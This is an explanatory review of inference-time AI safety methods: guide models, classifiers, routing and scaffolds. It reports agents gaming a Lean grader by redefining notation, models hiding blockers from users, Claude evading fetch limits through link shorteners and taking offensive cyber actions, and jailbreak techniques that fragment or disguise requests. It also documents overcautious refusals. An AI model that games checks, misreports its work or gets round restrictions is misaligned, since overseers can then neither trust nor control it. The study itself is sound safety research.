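A method called Nudging consults the guide, a small tuned model, only at some positions. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, give the rule as follows:

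1. The large model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. If its top token has a probability of at least 0.4, the program uses that token.
3. Otherwise, the program uses the guide's top token.
4. The large model continues from there.

This only helps if the large model gives no token a high probability at the points where an answer could turn out either safe or harmful. In the burglary example, the program would not consult the guide about the first token, because the large model gives "First" a probability of 90%.

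Gan and colleagues used guide models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to steer larger models with 8 or 9 billion that had only been pretrained. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and two of the six benchmarks tested safety. The Qwen guide made the larger Qwen model worse across the benchmarks and had mixed effects on the other families. The Llama and Gemma guides succeeded more often, within their own families and across them. On 100 school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 11% alone, 27% with the Qwen guide and 59% with the Gemma guide.

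Pairs in which the guide chose more than about a fifth of the tokens tended to do worse. Gan and colleagues think that a bad suggestion leads the large model into text where it is less certain, which triggers more suggestions. The correlation doesn't establish this, but another of their tests suggests that frequent intervention is more a result of the poor performance than its main cause. When they stopped all guidance after it reached 15% of tokens, mathematics scores fell in all four pairs tested.

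The overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict which pairs would work, so developers still have to test each pair. Gan and colleagues' method, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities according to how confident each model is. On the full test sets, it improved on Nudging by at most two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

### A guide from another model family

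Adding or mixing token scores normally requires both models to use the same vocabulary. *ALIGNBEAM*, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), removes this requirement. It converts each of the guide's 50 most likely tokens to text and looks for the same text in the large model's vocabulary. By default, it drops the roughly 12% of tokens that have no single match. It then averages the two models' probabilities and uses the three most likely tokens to start three drafts. The guide helps choose the first six tokens of each draft, the large model finishes the drafts alone, and a small judge model picks the least harmful draft.

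Averaging depends much less on the large model's coverage than emulated fine-tuning does. In the burglary example, an equal average gives "I" a probability of 46%. If the large model had given it 0.02%, the average would still be 45%.

Chawla and colleagues used a safety-trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to guide five larger models. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models refused, without and with guidance:

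| Underlying model | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained-only | 17.5 → 94.4 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| MedLlama-3 8B, medical | 40.2 → 91.7 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3 8B, financial | 29.6 → 94.8 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, mathematical | 11.2 → 80.6 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, pretrained-only | 91.9 → 95.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 |

On AdvBench, which contains plain harmful requests, the first four models gained 51 to 77 points. Qwen3 already refused most of these requests. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests in longer prompts, four models gained only 2 to 6 points and the financial model got worse. Chawla and colleagues attribute that drop to polite refusals that their list of refusal phrases missed. But the benchmark's own judge also recorded a small decline in safe answers, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

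The phrase list also affects the size of the AdvBench gains. Without guidance, the pretrained-only Llama model often wrote incoherent text, which is harmless but doesn't count as a refusal. The judge rated 52.5% of the model's answers harmless without guidance and 98.3% with it, a gain of 46 points, compared with 77 points using the phrase list.

According to the paper, results on WildJailbreak were weak because the guide influences only the first few tokens, while the harm can come later. The guide may also have missed some of the disguised requests, in which case guiding more tokens would not have helped.

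Guidance also made the models refuse more harmless requests. For the pretrained-only Llama, needless refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, a similar test. Changing the guide's weight barely affected the rate on OR-Bench-Hard, which suggests that the needless refusals came from the guide. A Llama Guard filter around the same model stopped more harmful requests but also blocked about 34.5% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard.

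### Subtracting an unsafe model

Contrastive decoding subtracts the token scores of a worse model from those of a better one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it in a pilot study in *CARE*. They multiplied the scores of an "uncensored" Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to behave badly, by a strength α and subtracted them from the scores of the instruction-tuned version. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. But the quality score for responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

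At full strength, the subtraction cancels everything the two models share, including grammar. Berdoz and colleagues explain that a token needed for grammar is likely under both models, so the ratio of its probabilities is close to one and the subtraction doesn't favour it. An unlikely token can have a very high ratio after a tiny change in probability. Their own decoding method therefore considers only tokens that are already plausible under the tuned model. Emulated fine-tuning has less of this problem because it adds the difference to a large model's complete scores.

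Hu and colleagues then corrected only text that a separate safety classifier had flagged. The program delays showing the user the latest 40 tokens. If the classifier flags the text, the program deletes those tokens and generates new ones, up to five times. With contrastive decoding at full strength, this lowered the share of harmful responses to 4.57% and kept the quality score at 49.6. Having the underlying model write a short self-criticism worked slightly better, with 4.53% harmful responses and a quality score of 56.0.

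Here an outside classifier did the detection that the model does itself in the self-critique loop, and the underlying model still did the revision. This division makes sense for a model that can write a safe answer but often fails to notice that its first one was harmful. Nearly 88% of this model's responses were harmless before any intervention, so it had plenty of safe behaviour to draw on. The result may therefore not carry over to a model that has only been pretrained.

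### The limit moves to the guide

Once the guide mostly determines how an answer begins, safety depends more on how well the guide recognises harm than on how often the underlying model would have refused. If the guide misses the harm in a request, giving it more weight doesn't help, and if it refuses too much, the whole system probably will too. In *ALIGNBEAM*'s tests with a pretrained-only Qwen2.5 7B, 80.2% of responses to HarmBench requests were harmless with a 0.5-billion-parameter guide, and 98.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

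Supplying safety from outside the model changes which models benefit most. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, trained only the smallest model in a family for safety and used it to guide larger ones. They report that outside guidance helped weakly aligned models such as Vicuna, on which methods based on self-reflection did poorly. Qwen3 was already so safe under many of the attacks that guidance improved its safety only a little.

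Even Shen and colleagues' method relies partly on the underlying model. Before answering, that model rates the request's risk from 0 to 10. The small model gets a weight of 0.9 if the rating is above 5 and 0.1 otherwise. During the answer, the program adds up the disagreement between the two models and intervenes only once the total is large enough. If the program intervened at the first token of the burglary example, "I" would have a probability of 81% with the high weight and 11% with the low one. The method therefore provides little guidance when the model mistakes a harmful request for a safe one.

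The guide model helps choose only the opening tokens, and the underlying model writes everything after them. With six guided tokens, DeepSeek-Math began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the guidance to 20 tokens for that model. They conclude that safety "can be loaned at inference time" from another model, but the DeepSeek-Math result suggests that the effect may not last much beyond the guided tokens.

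### Filters for questions and answers

A filter can work without any help from the underlying model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier before Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check prompts and another after it to check answers. They listed permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as ways to obtain restricted chemicals. They then had a model without harmlessness training generate examples of both, added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the resulting data. The output classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and generation stops if the estimate passes a threshold.

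The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from an unprotected model. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, and none of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even with all of that participant's reports combined.

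But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues built a version that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons, then tested it with automated attacks. It blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The evidence for this more practical version comes from automated tests, because the human attackers faced the prototype, which was too strict to deploy.

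Sharma and colleagues also compared the effects of training and filtering on a sample of prompts from the human test:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | About 16% |
| With harmlessness training | About 14% |
| With an input classifier as well | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The filters did far more than the training here, but the comparison somewhat understates the effect of training. Participants wrote these prompts to get past a model that already had safety training, so training would probably make more difference on plain requests. The first rate is also low because participants often reworded their questions until they were asking for something slightly different.

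### A cheaper filter that reads the model's internal state

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the earlier design. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a long computer program and have the model put them together. An attacker can also have the model disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looks harmless to a classifier that cannot see the question. Such tricks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that used fragments and disguised answers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

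In the new design, a classifier reads the answer together with the question. To save computation, the system first uses a linear probe to score the underlying model's internal state at each token. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed that state. The system then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and combines the two scores.

The table compares the designs. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's answers. Costs are relative to the older design.

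| Design | Serious breaches | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost savings are clear, but it is less certain that the last design is the most robust. At the first design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of at most one. The last design's advantage over the third is even smaller.

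Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, although experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

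The probe and the larger classifier work well together because their mistakes are less alike than those of two separate classifiers. Iyengar's result implies that a second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. But the probe also makes this filter depend partly on the underlying model's training, since it works only if that model's internal states differ between harmful and harmless text.

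### Sending a request to a weaker model

A scaffold can pass a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of returning a fallback refusal. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. If a classifier flags a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the system informs the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

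Routing limits the harm from a mistake in either direction. A security engineer with a legitimate question still gets a useful answer, and an attacker gets at most what Opus 4.8's abilities, training and safeguards allow. Routing therefore mainly prevents people from using the stronger model's extra abilities and does less to prevent harmful answers in general.

In over 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made some progress towards one in a brief initial test.

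Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had reported prompts that got past its filters. The prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a minor bypass, since weaker models could do the same things. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Access resumed on July 1.

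Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, accepting more false alarms so that an attacker who slightly misleads the classifiers gets only low-risk help. Anthropic says on its support page that Fable 5.1 uses the same kind of routing and that users should expect it often in cybersecurity work.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on which safeguards its developers use and how they test them. The legislation he proposes would require risk assessment, testing and auditing.

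### Why some harmful text cannot be filtered

No filter can work for every possible model, according to Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts and makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its builders can query the model during training, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights and architecture.
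- The filter must accept nearly all harmless prompts, of which there are many.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to write but that nobody can solve without a long computation.

Under these assumptions, for any suitable source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that the filter can't tell apart from the harmless ones. Producing the harmful prompts also takes about as long as producing the harmless ones. Ball and colleagues prove similar results for slower filters when the model cooperates with the attacker.

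Another theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist.

But this theorem matters only when harm is hard to recognise in the text, because, as Ball and colleagues point out, output filtering is otherwise trivial. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

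These results rule out a filter that is guaranteed to work for every model. They don't show that filters fail on the models people use, or how often. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack on AI filters is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the theorems more modestly, as part of an argument against general guarantees, and accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable.

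Ball and colleagues' conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety is therefore too broad for practical filters. A filter for weapons instructions looks for a fairly recognisable kind of harm. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also reads the model's internal state, which the theorem about prompts does not cover.

The theorem still identifies a real weakness, because practical filters usually have to use less compute than the models they protect. The attack that scattered pieces of a question exploited a similar gap, since the model could reassemble a request that the input classifier had missed. Checking the answer as well often exposed the attack, because the model had to put the pieces together to respond.

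### An overridden output and an unchanged disposition

A filter changes what reaches the user without changing what the model tends to write. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic removed the cybersecurity filters from Mythos 5 for selected organisations. In tests where nobody tried to evade the filters, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks. Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model when Anthropic released it.

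A software fault in Sharma and colleagues' human test also showed that the model could still write harmful answers behind its filter. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the harmful answers. The system had let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag, and the model had kept writing. This may not matter to the user while the filter works, but the old behaviour is available again if someone removes the filter, fools it or obtains the model's weights.

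A filter can also block only the harms it can detect. Some of the most successful participants in the same test reworded dangerous questions as innocent ones about everyday materials. The answers still contained some of the information on the scoring list, though Sharma and colleagues think many were much less useful than their scores would indicate. Builders also have to decide in advance which harms to look for. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, but not burglary, so whether Fable 5 explains how to break into a house depends mainly on its training.

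## Frontier models inside agent scaffolds

Unlike filters and guide models, most of the software around a deployed model is built for purposes other than safety, such as letting the model use tools, splitting a task into parts or having a second copy of the model check the work. This software can still change how safely the model behaves, although developers usually measure safety without it.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models that were at the frontier in February 2026. Each answered 2,617 test items in four configurations. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses, excluding empty ones and all of Gemini's answers on one benchmark, because an older Gemini model had produced them by mistake. He registered his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, which left him less room to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

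### Four ways to put the same question

- **Direct access.** The model gets the question in a single call and answers it.
- **ReAct.** The model writes a thought, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats this up to five times. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt.
- **Multi-agent critic.** The model answers, a second copy checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may revise once.
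- **Map-reduce delegation.** The model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, the workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the rest. A final call, the reducer, sees the original question and combines their answers.

Only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool, so that configuration was closer to a prompt for extra reasoning than to a working agent.

The four benchmarks were BBQ, on social bias; TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; a mixture of harmless and harmful requests from XSTest and OR-Bench; and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Across all of them, the models gave a safe or correct answer 75.9% of the time with direct access, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. These are the changes for each model, in percentage points:

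| Model | Direct access | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Even so, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

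The only benchmark with harmful requests shows how a better score can hide a loss of safety. Map-reduce raised the average score on it by 8.4 points, but 375 of the 500 requests were harmless, so a system that answered everything would score 75%. GPT-5.2's needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which would help a homeowner who asks how burglars get in. But Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

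### Opposite changes behind a flat average

In the sycophancy test, a user describes their background and views and then asks a multiple-choice question about a matter of opinion. An answer counts as non-sycophantic if it differs from the one the user would favour. The measure can't tell whether a model agrees in order to please or on the merits, so the changes are more informative than the levels. These are the percentages of non-sycophantic answers:

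| Model | Direct access | Critic | Map-reduce | Sub-questions that mention the user's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 32.2 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 58.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 25.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 38.3 |

On average, map-reduce barely changed scores, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. Each figure is based on about 500 answers and has a standard error of about two points, so the changes are too large to be due to chance.

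Under map-reduce, four of the five models ended between 29.8% and 33.4%, after starting between 11.0% and 49.0%. The scaffold seems to have removed much of the difference between these models. Part of the reason may be what each model wrote in its sub-questions. When Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 18.7% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% when they did not. For Llama 4 the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%, but it mentioned the user's views half as often as Opus did.

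Gringras found this pattern after the fact, by searching the sub-questions for keywords. The user's views may also matter more to some questions than to others, so the association doesn't prove that repeating those views caused the agreement. If the repetition did cause it, a scaffold designer could remove the views from the sub-questions. The effect would still depend on the model, because the model writes its own sub-questions.

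### When checking an answer makes it worse

In a separate experiment, Gringras varied the instructions in a scaffold while keeping its structure fixed. All six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions, first directly and then through three versions of a four-call chain. The mildest version had almost neutral instructions. The strongest told the model to reconsider rigorously, looking for bias on BBQ and for misconceptions on TruthfulQA. The table compares direct answers with those from the strongest version, in percent correct:

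| Model | BBQ, checking for bias | TruthfulQA, checking for misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3 → 94.0 | 98.3 → 98.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 → 89.7 | 92.7 → 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 → 79.7 | 90.7 → 93.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 → 87.7 | 69.0 → 87.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3 → 79.0 | 79.7 → 91.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7 → 66.7 | 83.7 → 90.0 |

Checking for bias lowered every model's BBQ score, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Checking for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. On BBQ, the neutral chain moved no score by more than 4 points, so the drops came from the wording of the bias check rather than the extra calls. On TruthfulQA, the extra calls sometimes contributed to the gains, and the neutral chain accounted for 10.3 of Llama 4's 18.7 points.

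*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier forum post about the study, explains the contrast by starting rates. Reconsidering overturns right answers as well as wrong ones, so it hurts where a model is usually right and helps where it is often wrong. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the chance that a review overturns a right answer, and c the chance that it corrects a wrong one. The new share is

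a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c.

With b = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the same review has opposite effects on a strong and a weak starting point:

| Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 points | 1.5 points | 87% |
| 60% | 6 points | 12 points | 66% |

The break-even point is c/(b + c), here 75%. On average, a model above it gets worse and one below it gets better. Repeated reviews with the same b and c would bring both models to 75%.

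The arithmetic is correct, but starting rates explain only part of the data. On TruthfulQA, models that started lower tended to gain more. On BBQ, however, Opus started highest and lost least, while Mistral started lowest and lost most. GPT-5.2 on BBQ and Gemini on TruthfulQA both started at 92.7%, yet GPT-5.2 fell by 13.0 points and Gemini rose by 4.3. So b and c must differ substantially between models and tasks. Mistral's net loss of 22.0 points from 88.7% on BBQ means that its review overturned at least about a quarter of its right answers, whereas Opus's loss requires only about one in forty.

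The paper is more cautious than the post. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, those with higher starting rates tended to lose more under map-reduce, but the correlation of −0.41 was barely statistically significant. Gringras calls this consistent with reconsideration but not proof of it. The correlation could also arise because the loss is calculated from the starting rate, and because a score near 100% has more room to fall than to rise.

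The design of the benchmarks probably explains more. About half of the BBQ passages don't contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell, but the rest do. Suppose a passage describes an old man and a young woman applying for a job, and says that the woman could not use the software. A model told to look hard for bias may still answer "cannot be determined" when asked who struggled with it. Across the six models, the share of such answers on passages that did contain the answer rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. TruthfulQA, by contrast, consists of questions with a tempting false answer, so extra suspicion usually helps a model answer correctly.

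The models therefore became more cautious rather than more prejudiced, and the forum post is misleading when it says that such prompts make bias worse. The critic in the main study had the same effect, raising accuracy on the unclear passages from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowering it on the clear ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. This overcaution is similar to refusing the homeowner's question, and it differs from the failure of the small models whose self-critiques missed harm altogether.

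Adding another agent can reverse some of the mistakes a bias checker makes. In a small test with DeepSeek, Gringras compared a two-agent system, in which one agent checked for bias, with a system that added a third agent to adjudicate. On 150 questions, the third agent restored 26 of the 29 correct answers that the checker had overturned and introduced no new errors. Accuracy was 88.7% with three agents and 80.7% with two, though the restored answers may not account for the whole difference.

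### Answer options that never reached the model

Most of map-reduce's apparent harm came from TruthfulQA, where the average fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and from BBQ. Both are multiple-choice tests, and the workers almost never received the answer options. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. In half of them, the question that the model split up included answer options. Those options never reached the first worker, and they reached the second in three runs and the third in five.

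Suppose a question asks what happens to people who swallow chewing gum and lists four possible answers. One worker may get only the question "How does the body digest gum?" and may write a correct paragraph that doesn't clearly match any of the answers. The reducer sees all four answers but has to choose using material that the workers wrote without considering them.

To test how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions. These are the numbers answered correctly:

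| Model | Direct access | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models recovered 103 of the 173 answers they had lost, or about 60%. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to have caused the original loss. On a similar set of 200 questions, asking the models to reason step by step with the options in view changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

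The forum post concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". That is roughly right for Opus but wrong for Llama 4, and the paper doesn't repeat it. Anyone who used this scaffold for multiple-choice questions would get the worse answers too, whatever their cause. But such a drop in score is poor evidence that delegation weakened the models' safety training.

The format of a question also affects models without any scaffold. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form, and the share of unbiased answers on BBQ was 94.3% and 99.2%. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of non-sycophantic answers in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus had the highest in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A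 language model graded the open-ended answers and a simple program graded the others, so some of the difference may come from the grading. Still, a ranking of models by how well they learned to avoid sycophancy shouldn't depend on the format of the questions.

Results from other scaffold studies need similar checks. The map-reduce design in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, lets workers see the original question. It lowered DeepSeek's BBQ score by 4 points on 50 questions, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28 on the same ones. A researcher's conclusion about "map-reduce" would therefore have depended heavily on which of the two designs they tested.

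Scoring errors can also produce false findings. Gringras first identified refusals by keywords, much as the ALIGNBEAM study did. That method would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. Keyword scoring showed DeepSeek becoming 14.2 points more lenient on borderline requests inside a scaffold, while scoring by a language-model judge showed a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction. In another test, a program that extracted the letter of the chosen answer counted the word "I" as an answer choice, which produced a 48-point gap between two frameworks. The gap shrank to 15 points after he fixed the error. He found it by reading the raw responses, and readers would be unlikely to detect a similar error in a study that reports only scores.

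Gringras built his test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, though map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when he left Opus out. His benchmarks also measure fairly mild failings in what models write. An agent can delete files, submit forms or attack a server, and a model that answers questions well won't necessarily behave well when it can take such actions.

### Instructions that change what an agent does

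In Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, the scaffold improved the models' behaviour without new training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, these two models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The company added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

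The models could therefore already report obstacles, and a prompt was enough to make them do it more often. In the terms used for selection, the new prompt raised the coverage of honest reports, which had been low. The result doesn't show that the default disposition changed. A developer who runs GPT-6.2 Astra in other software without such instructions should expect the original behaviour.

Training can change a model's default behaviour. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

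Changing a model's context doesn't always change its behaviour. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models took offensive actions that could do real harm, and Anthropic later examined why. One possible explanation was that the model believed it was in a simulation. The researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that it was not, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This is better evidence of a persistent disposition than the incident alone, because the weights stayed the same and the most obvious innocent explanation became weaker. But the edit added information without changing the assignment, so it doesn't show how the model would have responded to a plain instruction to stop. In some of the incidents, the models had tried to stop the task themselves. Anthropic considers offensive actions like these unlikely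 in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack.

### Restrictions as obstacles

Agents can also look for ways around the scaffold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

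The link-shortening case bears most directly on scaffolds because the limit was part of one. A filter on a chatbot's answers usually checks one answer at a time, but an agent with a task to finish can try one route after another and learn from each failure. This is resampling against an imperfect judge again, now done by the agent itself. If a restriction blocked 95% of the possible routes and the agent tried twenty at random, it would find an open one 64% of the time.

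These incidents show that Claude sometimes treats a restriction as a technical problem to solve. They don't show how often, because Anthropic reported the cases it found and gave no rate for comparable tasks. They also don't establish that the model understood a given limit as a prohibition, since a page that someone blocked on purpose looks much the same as one that failed to load because the connection broke.

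Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like a text filter, this restriction applies regardless of what the model tends to do. It removes the opportunity to bypass limits on live sites, but also prevents the model from doing anything useful there.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

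When several agents work together, part of each one's context comes from the others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on math problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One agent discovered that the grader blocked four Lean commands but not local notation. An agent could therefore redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement without altering its text. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

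It is hard to tell from such an incident whether the example corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well. In another case, agents shared exploits through a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Agents that copied the exploits may have been inclined to cheat anyway.

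An experiment could separate the two explanations by testing each agent alone and then showing it a teammate's cheat that was accepted. If agents that had behaved well alone began to cheat, the change could not be explained by an inclination that shows up when they are tested alone, and safety tests on single agents would miss the problem.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests that this could happen, because under its assumptions a suitable context makes a very rare behaviour common. That context could come from another agent's work as well as from a hostile user.

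In the Lean case, the grader accepted the fraudulent proofs, so the incident doesn't show whether rejecting them would have stopped the cheat from spreading. A scaffold can check each agent's work and reject cheats, but the other agents may still be able to read how a rejected cheat works. Keeping rejected work out of their context might therefore protect them better than rejection alone.
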